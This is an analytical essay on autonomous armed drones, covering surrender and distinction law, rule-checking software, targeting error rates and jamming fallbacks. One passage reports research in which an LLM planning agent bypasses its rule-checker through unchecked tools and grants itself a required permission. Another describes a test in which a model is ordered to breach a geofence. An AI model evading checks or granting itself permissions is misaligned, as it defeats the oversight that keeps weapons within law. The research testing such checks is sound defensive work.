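
The military advantage can change too. If fog cancels the helicopter flight at 04:50, silencing the radars is worth much less, and a risk that the commander accepted at 04:10 may have become excessive. A drone that has lost its link will keep acting on the commander's earlier judgement.

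### Surrender, wounds and hostile intent

The law of war protects enemy soldiers who have given up or can no longer fight. *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note from the British non-profit Article 36, lists those protected as people in the enemy's power, people left defenceless by wounds, sickness, shipwreck or unconsciousness, and people who have clearly expressed an intention to surrender. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, in a rule Sparrow quotes, also covers anyone who "should be recognized" as out of the fight, so an attacker's failure to notice is not always an excuse.

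A sensor reading may show little about whether someone is wounded. An infrared camera can show that a soldier is lying still, but he may be unconscious, asleep or aiming a rifle. The law protects him only if he is unconscious. A human observer can't always tell either, but he can look for blood or a medic and may have seen what happened a minute earlier.

Hostile intent matters mostly in defence, when rules of engagement allow force against someone who seems about to attack. In *Cutting the Cord*, a paper for the Air War College, US Air Force officer Trsek (2014) accepts that a machine can't feel threatened, so people would have to turn hostile acts and intent into measurable criteria. Trsek thinks this is achievable for air combat, where pilots can already engage aircraft they can't yet see, more than 20 or 30 miles away, based on electronic emissions, flight profile, point of origin and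 similar evidence. Software could apply the same criteria, and a commander could set how certain the identification must be before the weapon fires. A high threshold reduces mistakes, but the weapon may then fail to fire at a real threat.

Trsek limits the proposal to "things, not people", which seems wise. A fighter aircraft that crosses a front line at speed with its radar on has few innocent reasons to be there. Three pickup trucks racing towards a checkpoint might carry attackers or families escaping shellfire, and their speed and direction could be the same in either case. Human judgement can also fail. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq misidentified two US Black Hawk helicopters by sight as Soviet-made Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. The helicopters' identification equipment also had the wrong settings, so a program that relied on its signals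 would have received the same bad information.

A drone has one advantage over a frightened soldier, because nobody on board dies if the enemy shoots it down. The commander can therefore forbid it to fire in self-defence, so that it doesn't have to judge whether someone intends to attack it. This is harder to do when the drone is protecting troops.

### The case for judgement before launch

Robert Work argues that people can make the decision that matters before launching the weapon. Under the standard he proposes for CNAS, commanders have exercised appropriate human judgement if the weapon's selection and attack of targets are "tied directly to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack". Software may then detect, classify and attack targets without further oversight, within the limits of law, ethics, space and time that people have authorised.

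Work mainly argues that approving each skeet's attack would be impractical, because skeets attack within seconds of release and a single dispenser would require 40 operators. Armed forces have never demanded that much supervision even of unguided weapons. He also fears that requiring live supervision would push commanders back to less precise weapons, which could harm more civilians.

This is convincing for skeets, which strike a group of tanks moments after a person picks it. But the standard depends heavily on the word "directly", and Work doesn't specify how far a sequence can stretch before it is no longer tied directly to a person's decision. The radar drone may strike an hour after its commander signed the order, at a spot she has never seen. When Pentagon leaders rejected LOCAAS, they evidently wanted more than a deliberate decision at launch for such large and long searches.

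The delay is less of a problem in the headquarters example from the United States' 2018 paper. The commander may lawfully attack the complex, so it matters little legally which part of it the drone's software selects. She must still consider any civilians inside, and soldiers who surrender there are still protected from attack. A drone's camera could show a white flag, which might make that protection harder to ignore than it is for a gun crew ten kilometres away.

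The United States' 2019 paper extends the reasoning to targets unknown at launch. A commander who expects a tank attack through a mountain pass can lay anti-tank mines without a particular tank in mind. Similarly, she can respect the principle of distinction when using an autonomous weapon if she intends to attack only military objectives and the weapon is reliable enough to do so.

Deveraux wants Pentagon policy to set a threshold similar to Work's standard, and he uses the headquarters example to argue that ethical use depends on limits for each mission. But the example only partly supports his argument. It works because the entire area is a target, whereas the supply route he imagines drones watching is only a place where targets may pass, so a boundary around the route doesn't make everything inside it lawful to attack.

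In a later submission to the UN, the United States repeated its view that legality depends on how people use a weapon and what they expect it to do. But an expectation that was reasonable at launch can be wrong by the time of the strike.

### The case against

The ICRC's 2021 position paper draws attention to this gap. The commander doesn't know the exact target, time or place of the strike, and so has to rely on the circumstances at launch. By the time of the strike, a family may have stopped beside the radar, or its crew may have surrendered. Attackers can meet their duty to call off the strike only if a person or a sensor can detect the change.

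The United States accepts part of this. It said in its 2018 paper that even an attack on an authorised target could be "unintended" if the facts had changed significantly since the authorisation, for example because the two sides had negotiated a ceasefire. American policy relies on time limits to reduce this risk. A shorter limit makes it less likely that something important will change, but it doesn't stop the drone from attacking if a ceasefire begins before the limit expires.

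In passages of *Robots and Respect* that Deveraux quotes, Sparrow argues that a weapon could reliably tell combatants from civilians and still fail to identify legitimate targets, because legitimacy depends on context, often political context. Faster attacks and better cameras wouldn't fully answer this objection. A militia that changed sides last night may still have the same uniforms and vehicles, and the drone would attack it until its new allies updated the drone's order.

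Sparrow's *Twenty Seconds to Comply* gives two reasons why surrender is harder to recognise than a tank. Surrender is an action, so software would have to notice that soldiers have dropped their weapons, left cover and raised their hands, perhaps through smoke. The signals also vary with the circumstances, so the software would have to interpret intentions. Computer vision has improved greatly since 2015, which weakens the first reason more than the second.

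He considers four remedies: asking a human controller for permission, restricting the targets or munitions, using surrender beacons, and confining the weapons to particular kinds of warfare. He doubts any of them would entirely succeed. Asking permission requires a link to the controller, for instance, and a beacon would protect only soldiers who had one. If the remedies failed, soldiers on the winning side would die too, since enemy soldiers who can't surrender have good reason to keep fighting.

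Deveraux nevertheless quotes Sparrow as accepting that weapons which can't reliably recognise surrender could still be ethical in roles where the question "seldom, if ever, arises". Submarines, warships, fighter aircraft and radar installations are comparatively easy to recognise, and in some kinds of warfare there may be no civilian objects nearby. But Sparrow also distinguishes weapons on a "tight" leash from those on a "long" one, depending on how much they can do independently between release and impact. Soldiers have hardly any chance to surrender to a missile that arrives within seconds, but plenty of time to try under a drone that circles for 40 minutes. His concession therefore applies more clearly to a missile fired at a radar than to a drone that loiters above it.

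In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* (2022), the philosopher Leonard Kahn judges autonomous weapons by whether they act as a responsible combatant would. He accepts that the fairly primitive weapons then available could violate the principle of distinction, but thinks future ones need not. He imagines an officer who can capture a vital position either with soldiers who are likely to violate that principle or with machines that are much better at observing it. In his view the officer may use the machines, and must use them if capturing the position would also prevent large-scale abuse of civilians. Deveraux cites Kahn for the claim that "there is no algorithm for determining whether someone is a combatant", but Kahn reports this as an argument made by people who want a ban.

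The argument he reports identifies a real difficulty. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, as Article 36 points out, and a man who fires at soldiers in the morning and works in his field in the afternoon may look much the same both times. But the lack of an exact rule for telling the difference can't settle the matter, because soldiers don't have one either. CNAS cites an analysis in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan, and people made most of those mistakes. Commanders need to know how well a particular weapon performs in a particular place. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) responds to critics who doubt that autonomous weapons can recognise civilians, the surrendering and the wounded. It acknowledges "very real limitations" but still presents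 modern systems as a step towards less brutal warfare.

### A radar, a road and people on foot

Where a drone is used can determine whether using it is acceptable or reckless. Trsek expresses the risk of using a weapon as R = Pf × C, where Pf is the probability that it fails to identify the right target and C is the consequence. Suppose software wrongly identifies something as a radar in one attack out of a hundred. A commander might accept that where the object most likely to be mistaken for a radar is an abandoned truck, but not where it is an ambulance. The formula doesn't cover a target that the software identified correctly but that has since become protected, so the commander also has to consider how quickly the target's status could change and how long ago a person last checked it.

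A drone might be given ten minutes to find a mobile air-defence radar on an uninhabited plateau. People can settle the route, search and ranking beforehand, and the radar's signal identifies it. Even the worst attack within the limits should harm few or no civilians, so the commander can judge proportionality in advance. The crew might try to surrender, but they have little time. This is the sort of role for which Sparrow makes his concession. Supporters of advance judgement and most of its critics could probably agree on this attack. They would disagree again if the crew drove the radar into a village, although it would still match the profile. A day-long search would also change the answer, because shepherds could arrive or the two sides could agree a ceasefire.

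On a road that soldiers and civilians share, tanks are the easier targets to identify. Sparrow thought in 2015 that existing systems could tell them from civilian cars and trucks. It is harder to decide how far the drone must stay from other traffic when it fires. If it must not fire within 200 metres of a civilian vehicle, it will hardly ever fire on a busy road, but if the commander cuts the distance to 20 metres, it may fire when a bus is 25 metres away. A person watching could wait for a quiet stretch, or decide that this tank isn't worth the risk.

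It is also hard to be sure that a truck is military. The United States' 2019 paper says that whether people may rely on a machine's assessment depends partly on how often it mistakes civilian objects for military ones, what the other evidence suggests and how urgent the decision is. If mistakes are common, the other evidence contradicts the machine and the decision isn't urgent, people should seek more information before striking. A drone that finds six trucks on a road used by aid convoys may well be in that situation, and without a link it can't refer the decision to a person. Commanders should therefore leave decisions about trucks to people.

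The United States could reply, as it suggests in the same paper, that a system which targets enemy forces entering an area could be more discriminating than a minefield or artillery fire, and that using it might even be a precaution commanders should take. The comparison is fair if the commander would otherwise have lawfully mined or shelled the road. She could hardly have done either lawfully on a road full of refugees, so the drone would add an attack instead of replacing a worse one. Judging the attack in advance is more defensible if she can close the road and confirm that civilians have left.

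People on foot are the hardest case because whether they can lawfully be attacked may change in seconds, for example when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. Deveraux sees no technological reason why a machine couldn't identify a fighter by his weapon, enemy uniform and presence in enemy-controlled territory, and he expects the nuances of surrender to become manageable as technology progresses. But a wounded soldier lying beside his rifle can still match all three cues. Deveraux adds that these weapons don't have to target fighters on foot, and excluding such fighters seems the better policy for now.

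Artillery makes it hard to defend that exclusion as absolute. The law allows a gun crew to shell an occupied trench, even though shells can't recognise wounds or surrender. A drone that could attack only inside that trench, and only for half a minute, would do much the same thing, so the reasoning about the headquarters complex might cover it. The comparison no longer holds if the drone then hovers overhead and attacks the survivors one by one. By then some will be wounded and others may be trying to surrender, and the commander made her decision before any of this happened.

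## How does software check an action against the rules?

A commander can exclude soldiers on foot from a drone's targets, but the exclusion has little effect unless the drone's software enforces it. Engineers usually divide this work between two parts of the software. One part proposes an action, such as firing a missile at an object it has labelled as a radar. A separate rule-checker compares the proposal with the limits in the mission order, then passes it to the weapon or blocks it. For the radar mission, the checker would test each limit in turn, such as whether the object is inside the square and whether the drone has an attack left, and would block the missile launch if any limit was not met.

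The part of the software that proposes actions is often a neural network, a program that learns from examples, and even its makers can't list everything it might do. The checker can be a page of if-then rules that a lawyer and an engineer read together, and it can stay the same when a supplier replaces the network.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, worked out a detailed version of this design in the late 2000s with money from the US Army Research Office. He called it an "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine within a set speed. Just Security's *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, a summary of Arkin's 2009 book, lists it beside other designs, such as one that prevents a robot from selecting an unlawful action in the first place and one that adjusts the robot's constraints after it has acted.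 The governor works as follows:

1. Once a person has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, the robot's control software proposes an attack.
2. The governor turns sensor data, maps and mission details into simple statements, such as "the target is near a medical facility". Each identification has a certainty value, and it counts only if it passes a threshold that people set before the mission.
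3. The governor loads its rules. Prohibitions from the law of war sit in a permanent store, which people can change only with a special two-key permission. The rules of engagement for the current mission sit in a temporary one.
4. It tests the prohibitions. If even one applies, there is no attack.
5. It tests the obligations, for instance an order to engage enemy convoys. If none applies, there is no attack either.
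6. It searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that should cause the least harm, then looks up whether that much harm is acceptable for a target of this importance. If nothing passes, there is no attack.
7. Otherwise the attack goes ahead. After a refusal, the governor reports which rule was responsible, so that the planning software or a human commander can try something else.

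Arkin's robot fires only if its orders oblige it to. This is stricter than the law of war, which permits attacks on military objectives but doesn't require them. If the planners forget an obligation, the robot holds its fire on a target they wanted attacked. Forgetting a prohibition can instead cause an attack that should have been forbidden. For example, if there is no rule about cemeteries and the orders require attacks on groups of enemy soldiers, the robot attacks soldiers gathered at a graveside.

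In the sixth step, the software checks proportionality by looking up the attack in a table. People have sorted targets into five levels of importance and expected harm into four, and whoever filled in the table decided how much harm each level of importance justifies. At the lowest level of importance, the table permits an attack only if it should cause no collateral damage, while at the highest it permits even high damage. Communications of the ACM describes a companion program, the "responsibility advisor", which gives people an override.

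Arkin's group tested the governor in a simulator on a drone whose control software proposed an attack on every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery inside the area where the mission allowed attacks. The governor blocked the strike because its rules protected cultural landmarks. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings, although the people in the taxi might still have died. The orders allowed limited collateral damage, so the attack went ahead.

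These simulations tested whether the logic reached the right answer from the facts it was given, not whether a real drone could establish those facts. Arkin openly assumed that machines would one day be able to identify targets accurately and report how certain they were, and he made up the weapon data and the table of acceptable harm for the demonstration. In the cemetery case, the governor blocked the attack because the soldiers were near a landmark on its map. It had not recognised a funeral, and it might well have allowed the same attack on mourners in an unmarked field. The governor is also programmed to treat surrendered or wounded enemies as non-combatants and to tell friendly forces to take them prisoner, but other software has to recognise the surrender first.

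### What the makers say they have built

Arms makers now describe similar layers, mostly in general terms. *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026), by the British company BAE Systems, describes a "deterministic layer" that checks every proposed action against rules of engagement, human authorisation, safety policies and geofences (map boundaries the machine may not cross). A deterministic layer always gives the same answer to the same input. The company says the layer covers both quick reactions and longer plans. These are a manufacturer's claims about its own design, and it gives no test results to support them. Even if the claims are accurate, a deterministic checker with a faulty rule will give the same wrong answer every time.

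The American company Anduril makes Lattice, software that lets one operator direct a team of uncrewed aircraft. According to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* (2026), Lattice breaks the operator's intent into tasks and proposes actions, but it doesn't authorise lethal force by itself. The article calls this arrangement human-on-the-loop. But if a person has to approve each attack, a human is in the loop, and that person checks the attack rather than software.

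Prus, in *U.S. Air Force selects Anduril Lattice mission autonomy software*, reports Anduril's account of how it tested Lattice. The company says that in early 2025 it still needed to better explain why its software took particular actions. It rebuilt the product, hired former fighter pilots and developed tools to help human pilots understand the aircraft's decisions. Good explanations help pilots and investigators but don't block actions that break the rules, and the account doesn't mention a separate rule-checker.

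Hivemind, competing software from Shield AI, seems closer to Arkin's design. The Lieber Institute article describes independent monitors that keep Hivemind within predefined safe limits and leave logs for reviewers. But an aircraft could stay within safe flight limits and still attack a bus.

The US Air Force has confirmed one flight with both products. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* quotes a colonel who said that on 24 February 2026 an Anduril aircraft flew with Shield AI's software and then switched to a second system without landing. Anduril later identified the second system as Lattice. The Lieber Institute article presents the flight as a concrete demonstration of how developers can support compliance with the law of war, which seems to overstate the result. The flight showed that two companies' programs could fly the same aircraft through the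 same mission points. The article doesn't describe anyone ordering an unlawful attack to see what would stop it, and it acknowledges that outsiders will find it difficult to fully validate proprietary software, especially under jamming.

The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* reports another February flight, in which Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software interpreted and executed an operator's commands for four hours. That tests whether software carries out orders, whereas a rule-checker is meant to stop it from carrying out orders that it shouldn't.

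### Rules that a machine can read

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for programs that help military staffs with jobs such as planning medical evacuations. These programs use a language model, the technology behind chatbots, and don't control weapons. The checker tries each proposed action on a copy of a simulated world and lets the action proceed only if the result breaks no rule.

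In one of their cases, the planning program obtains a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, edits the free text of the cargo list to mention ammunition, and sends the aircraft across. Each step is permissible by itself, but together they misuse the medical emblem. To catch this, the checker needs the aircraft's location, a record of when it received the marking, and the contents of the cargo list.

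The researchers wrote nine such violations for each of two fictional missions. A simpler checker that judged each action without any record of earlier ones missed two-thirds of the violations and refused a third of the legitimate requests. The full version stopped all nine when the researchers set it to refuse doubtful cases as well as clear ones. In a larger simulation, a planning program that didn't take the rules into account broke them in 77 percent of 400 runs. With the checker in place, the program never broke the rules, but it delivered in 85 percent of runs instead of all of them, because in the others it couldn't reach a permitted hospital.

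To check an armed drone's actions against its rules, the software also needs a record of what the drone has already done. If the rules limit the drone to two missile launches, for example, the software can reject a third only if it has counted the first two.

Kekatos and colleagues then found ways around their own checker. Three of the planning program's tools could put a patient's record in a forbidden place without passing through the relevant check. The program could also grant itself the permission that a rule required. The researchers fixed both faults and concluded that good rules don't help if some route to the action avoids them. The same problem would arise near the village in the river order, where the operator must approve each attack. The checker would have to verify that the approval came from the operator and not from another part of the drone's software. The most important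 part of BAE's claim to test is therefore the word "every", because the checker may miss some routes to an action.

The results are limited because the researchers designed the violations themselves. The checker also screens text only for words on a fixed list, so a reworded cargo list would get past it.

Someone also has to turn the commander's order into rules the checker can run. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes that planners write a mission plan in the ordinary military format and pair its paragraphs with machine rules. Each rule states a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice the system must give. An officer would approve the text and the rules together, and dedicated hardware on the aircraft would apply the rules with or without a radio link. The paper's example is a fictional rescue drone in the mountains. It leaves lethal weapons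 to a later paper and lists empirical validation among its open questions.

Pairing each coded rule with its written paragraph makes mismatches easier to spot, but an officer who can't read code might still approve a rule that counts hits when the paragraph refers to shots. Staffs would need to test the rules on examples before anyone signs them.

A language model could avoid some of this translation by reading the written rules directly. *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulation of drones and ground robots guarding a checkpoint. The system finds the three written rules whose wording is closest to a command, and a language model proposes a response. The same model, with different instructions, then judges whether the response complies with the rules. Results varied widely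 among the four models tested, and the smallest did best, with a 100 percent success rate and a delay of about four seconds.

This is more flexible than Arkin's governor but harder to trust with a weapon. The rule that matters may not rank in the top three if its wording differs from the command's. A judge that runs on the same model as the proposer may also repeat the proposer's mistake. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War (2025)* sets out a way to measure language models' targeting choices against the law of war and a US-style threshold for civilian casualties. That could help a buyer choose the model that proposes actions, but even a high-scoring model would need a separate check to stop its occasional bad proposal.

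### When the recognition software is wrong

Even a faultless checker relies on the recognition software to identify targets correctly. If that software labels a water tank on a farm trailer as a radar, the checker will confirm that the "radar" is inside the permitted area and that the time is right. It will then allow the missile to strike, and the log will record the attack as complying with every rule.

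Suppose an area contains 5 enemy radars and 200 other objects that resemble them, and the drone examines all 205. The software detects 90 percent of the radars and raises a false alarm on 2 percent of the other objects. The false alarm rate is low, but the other objects are so numerous that the software produces nearly as many false alarms (4 on average) as correct identifications (4.5).

| | Permissive setting | Strict setting |
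|---|---|---|
| Radars identified correctly | 90% of 5 = 4.5 | 70% of 5 = 3.5 |
| Other objects identified as radars | 2% of 200 = 4 | 0.2% of 200 = 0.4 |
| All identifications | 8.5 | 3.9 |
| Share that are right | 53% | 90% |
| Radars missed | 0.5 | 1.5 |

These are averages over many such searches. In general, if there are R radars and S similar objects, and the software has a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, then

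share of identifications that are right = dR / (dR + fS).

The share of correct identifications depends on the place as much as on the software. With only one radar among the same 200 objects, the permissive setting would produce 0.9 correct identifications and 4 wrong ones, so 18 percent would be correct. With 20 radars, 82 percent would be correct. A manufacturer can measure d and f, but only the commander's intelligence staff can estimate R and S for a given place and time.

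### The threshold is the commander's choice

The two settings differ only in their threshold, the score an object must reach before the software counts it as a target. On average, the software finds one more radar at the permissive setting than at the strict one and makes 3.6 more wrong identifications.

Whether that exchange is good depends on the consequences of a wrong identification, as in Trsek's formula, and of a missed radar, which might bring down a helicopter full of wounded soldiers. An engineer who sets the threshold at the factory doesn't know what those consequences will be. Arkin's design is better because people set the threshold for each mission, and the commander should be the one who sets it.

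The choice of setting also depends on the other limits in the order. Suppose the drone may attack only twice and fires at the first two objects it identifies as radars. If neither missile misses, it will hit about one radar on average with the permissive setting and 1.8 with the strict one. The strict setting is then better for both the helicopters and civilians, unless the drone runs out of time before it finds a second target. With ten missiles, the permissive setting would hit more radars, and the commander would have to decide how many wrong attacks an extra radar is worth.

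A second sensor can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. If each sensor wrongly accepts 2 percent of objects that resemble the target, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.04 percent of those objects will fool both. But mistakes are often related. A civilian airfield's radar, for example, could fool both sensors.

### Decoys and unfamiliar conditions

An enemy can deliberately make the software less accurate by setting out decoys. Suppose there are ten, and the software mistakes them for radars as often as it recognizes real ones. On the strict setting, it will then identify, on average, 3.5 radars, 7 decoys and 0.4 other objects as radars, so only 32 percent of its identifications will be right. Raising the threshold won't help, because the software will reject real radars at the same rate as decoys. Decoys in an empty field only waste missiles, but a decoy beside an isolated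 farmhouse puts the people inside in danger, and the river order doesn't require the drone to break off an attack near a house.

Disguise can also protect a real target. The river order forbids attacks on anything that carries a red cross, so an enemy crew could keep the drone away by unlawfully painting one on their radar. The commander should still accept missing this target, because a drone that attacks red crosses its software flags as suspicious will eventually attack an ambulance.

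Error rates can also change without any deception. Testers measure them under particular conditions, and snow, smoke, a new camouflage net or an unfamiliar make of farm machine can make the software much less accurate while its confidence scores stay high. Suppose fog lowers detection on the strict setting to 50 percent and raises false alarms to 2 percent. On average, 2.5 of 6.5 identifications will then be right, or 38 percent, compared with 90 percent on the same setting in clear weather.

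The rule-checker can't correct this, but it can enforce a visibility limit if the commander writes one and the drone has a sensor to measure visibility. Arkin suggested that a robot could look for more evidence when its certainty was too low. This is sensible but works only if the software's certainty falls when its accuracy does.

### What can tests establish?

Tests can provide strong evidence that a checker follows its rules, because the rules are explicit and a computer can generate thousands of cases. In tests by Kekatos and colleagues, generated cases exposed a fault that the researchers' hand-written cases had missed, which made the checker refuse a legitimate data feed 33 times out of 33. The researchers also ran their timing rules through an independent program, and both programs flagged the same six moments out of 32.

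Testers also need to record what stopped a forbidden action. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness (2026)* includes a test in which a language model is ordered to fly a drone far outside its geofence. Under the main scoring rule, the system passes if the flight doesn't happen, whether the model declined the order or the geofence blocked it. A stricter rule counts only the blocks. The main rule is reasonable for judging whether the aircraft stayed safe, but when the model declines, the trial doesn't test the geofence. A buyer who sees only the overall pass rate could miss a faulty geofence until they install a different model that attempts the flight.

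Recognition is harder to test because testers can only take samples. Kekatos and colleagues point out that even though their checker caught all nine violations, its true failure rate could have been almost 30 percent. To be 95 percent confident that a false-alarm rate is below 0.2 percent, testers would have to show the software about 1,500 different objects and get no false alarms. The result would apply only to the sort of terrain, weather and objects in the sample, so it wouldn't cover new kinds of enemy decoy.

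Stumborg and colleagues want tests to represent the depth, breadth and complexity of the expected environment as far as practicable. They also want to turn ethical principles into contract terms that testers can measure. For example, a contract could set a maximum false-alarm rate for civilian trucks at dusk and in light fog, and testers could check whether the supplier's system meets it.

A software update can make those results out of date. Blycha and colleagues warn that if a supplier retrains a system after its legal review, the reviewed system is no longer the one in use. After such an update, a checker with unchanged rules may still pass all its own tests even though the recognition software it relies on has become worse at telling a radar from a water tank.

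## What does the drone do when the link fails or the plan no longer fits?

A rule-checker can block a forbidden attack, but the commander also has to decide in advance what the drone does next, using the fallback plan and abort criteria in the mission order. These cover problems that might arise when no one can contact the drone. The drone beyond the river, for example, might lose its radio link, lose track of its position or find a car beside its target.

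### How links fail

Russian units use two kinds of jammer against drones, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 paper based on dozens of interviews. Portable jammers protect valuable equipment out to 200 or 300 metres, and larger ones with powerful generators disrupt much wider areas. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces complains that Ukrainian jammers frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones too. Links can also fail without jamming when a hill, a building or, over longer distances, the curve of the Earth blocks the signal. A relay can carry the signal around the obstacle, but one isn't always available. Some drones unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them, which no one can jam, but they can fly only as far as it reaches.

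A drone at 100 km/h covers the last 250 metres to its target in nine seconds. A portable jammer beside a tank cuts the link during those seconds, just as the pilot is trying to hit the tank.

The ground station typically sends the drone a short message at regular intervals, and the drone's software treats the link as lost if none arrives for a set number of seconds. If the limit is too short, the drone may abandon its mission whenever it passes behind a clump of trees. If the limit is 36 seconds, a drone flying at 100 km/h travels a kilometre before it registers the loss, and nobody can change its orders during that time. Signal measurements can help show why the link failed. CSIS describes a Ukrainian guidance system, the VGI-9, that shows the pilot both the strength of the received signal and its ratio to the background noise. Both usually fall when the drone is behind a hill, whereas a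 jammer may add so much noise that the ratio falls while the measured strength stays high.

A link can also fail in one direction, so that the operator still sees the camera picture but her commands no longer reach the drone. If the drone attacks unless she objects, its software must be able to tell whether she has no objection or her objection didn't arrive. It can do this only if her station keeps confirming that commands are getting through.

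### Six possible fallbacks

| Fallback | Military cost | Risk to civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Fly home | Mission fails | Low if the route and landing site are safe |
| Circle and try again | Uses up fuel and time; exposes the drone to fire | Low unless the drone runs out of power over houses |
| Land or disable itself | Loses the drone, perhaps to the enemy | Explosives or wreckage on the ground |
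| Continue without attacking | Targets may escape before anyone can attack them | Low from the drone itself, but others may fire on an old report |
| Finish an attack already approved | Low, though the target may have moved | People who arrive after the approval |
| Go on choosing targets | Lowest, but nobody can recall the drone | Usually the highest; depends on the place, the limits and the sensors |

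CSIS wrote in 2026 that most current drones fall out of the sky or drift off course when they lose their link. For an armed drone, a planned fallback is better than that, even if it is only a landing in an empty field.

Flying home is usually the safest choice for civilians, but it lets an enemy with a jammer turn back every drone without shooting any down. Circling works if the interruption is short. The drone can also fly on through the jamming. The VGI-9 has a "cruise control" for this, which holds height, speed and direction. Once the drone is through, the pilot can take over again and look for a target.

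In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, US Army intelligence officer Matthew Corbett describes a more ambitious way for drones to continue a mission without attacking. In his fictional example, jamming cuts off several drones searching for a list of enemy systems. Each drone then carries out tasks that people loaded before launch. It visits the suspected locations in order, compares what its camera detects with the list, and works out the coordinates of anything that matches. It then flies back towards the place where it lost the link, and on towards its operator if necessary, until it can report. People can then decide whether to attack, for example with artillery.

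This keeps people in charge of each attack, but it takes time. A drone that finds a radar eight kilometres beyond the point where it lost contact needs almost five minutes to fly back to that point at 100 km/h, and the radar may have moved by the time anyone fires. Corbett acknowledges that no military drone yet has all the necessary technology.

### Tests that repeat in flight

Abort criteria also cover problems that have nothing to do with the link. The software has to keep repeating them as tests during the flight, because a result from a minute ago may no longer hold. For the river mission, the tests would include:

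- Time: will the window close before a missile can arrive?
- Boundary: is the drone, or the point its missile would hit, too near the edge of the square or the hospital zone?
- Position: how large could the error in the drone's estimated position be?
- Target: do the radar signal and the camera picture still match the profile?
- Civilians: is there a car, bus or ambulance within 200 metres of the target?
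- Faults: are the sensors, the missiles and the rule-checker working?

If a car is too close to the target radar, the drone calls off that attack and can look for another radar. If the rule-checker has failed, the drone should abandon the mission. In other cases, it may be able to ask an operator before continuing. The Department of Defense also accepts this when a weapon can't keep within its limits.

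Each test needs a third result besides pass and fail, because the sensors don't always give a clear reading. A camera blinded by smoke detects no cars, even if the road is full of them. If the software records only "no car detected", the drone will attack through the smoke. The order should treat a blocked view as a failed test wherever civilians might be present. The enemy can then protect a radar by lighting smoke beside it, and the commander has to accept that some radars will survive this way.

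### How far inside the boundary must the drone stop?

Jammers often block satellite navigation as well as the control link, which leaves the drone with inertial navigation and its drift. If the error grows by 1 percent of the distance flown, then after 20 kilometres it is

0.01 × 20,000 m = 200 m.

When the software calculates that the drone is 150 metres inside the square, the drone may be 50 metres outside it. The drone must therefore stay at least 200 metres from the edge, and planners must widen the one-kilometre zone around the hospital to 1.2 kilometres. The drone also needs room to turn, and at 100 km/h it covers 140 metres in five seconds, so it should start turning about 340 metres before the boundary.

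The necessary margin grows during the flight. A 40-minute search at 100 km/h covers about 67 kilometres, which would bring the error to about 670 metres. A margin that wide on every side of the square would leave only about 75 of its 100 square kilometres usable, before allowing room to turn.

Small areas become unusable much sooner. After 50 kilometres the error is 500 metres, which is the distance from the centre of a one-kilometre-wide cell to its edge. The detailed map that Carey proposes would therefore work only for drones that can correct their position often enough.

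Drones can correct the navigation error by recognising landmarks. CSIS reports that Ukrainian long-range drones compare what their sensors detect with stored satellite images and terrain data. Fog or a wide expanse of similar snow-covered fields makes this harder. The 1 percent is also a round figure. If it describes the typical error, some flights will do worse, so planners need a wider margin. In purely inertial systems, the error grows with time more than with distance, but the drone still has to stop short of the boundary.

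### The last useful moment

An abort works only while the drone or its missile can still avoid the target. Suppose a small attack drone dives at 100 km/h and needs two seconds to turn away, so an abort comes too late within about 56 metres of the target. CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds. With a three-second delay and one more second to react, a pilot has to start reacting about 170 metres from the target. A portable jammer at the target with a range of 200 metres will already have cut the link by then, so only software can call off the attack in the final seconds.

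The drone at the river fires missiles, which makes the timing harder. If a missile takes ten seconds to reach a radar, a car driving towards that radar at 50 km/h covers 139 metres before impact. The car could be just over 200 metres away at launch, which the order allows, and only about 60 metres away at impact. To keep moving cars 200 metres away at impact, the commander would have to set the abort distance at about 340 metres. Crews can steer some guided missiles away from the target after launch, so they can abort closer to impact. Without a link, the software would have to steer the missile itself, to an empty spot that people had chosen beforehand or that its sensors could find.

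### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Terminal guidance lets a drone finish an attack after a jammer has cut the link. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, a 2026 opinion article, says full autonomy remains rare in Ukraine and that drones mostly use autonomy to reach chosen targets, navigate through jamming or avoid collisions. With the VGI-9, the pilot flies to the area, finds a target on the screen and locks the software on to it. The drone then flies itself into the target. If the link survives, the pilot can still adjust its course slightly, such as towards thinner armour. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a module for about $50 to $100. One of its algorithms follows the target and another flies the drone, while a neural network keeps updating the target's outline.

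CSIS reports that this kind of guidance raises the share of successful strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. The figures come from interviewees in several Ukrainian military organisations and companies, not from a controlled test, and the companies have an interest in reporting high success rates. Kirichenko (2025), on a US Army War College podcast page, reports a rise from 30–50 percent to around 80 percent.

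The two claims roughly agree about drones with guidance but not about drones without it. Pilot skill may explain the difference. Frontline operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap drones succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time, while highly skilled pilots usually reach 30 to 50 percent. An average pilot may therefore gain far more from the software than an expert. CSIS also says guidance makes success three to four times more likely, but that fits only the top of its range for success without guidance, since a rise from 10 to 70 percent would be sevenfold.

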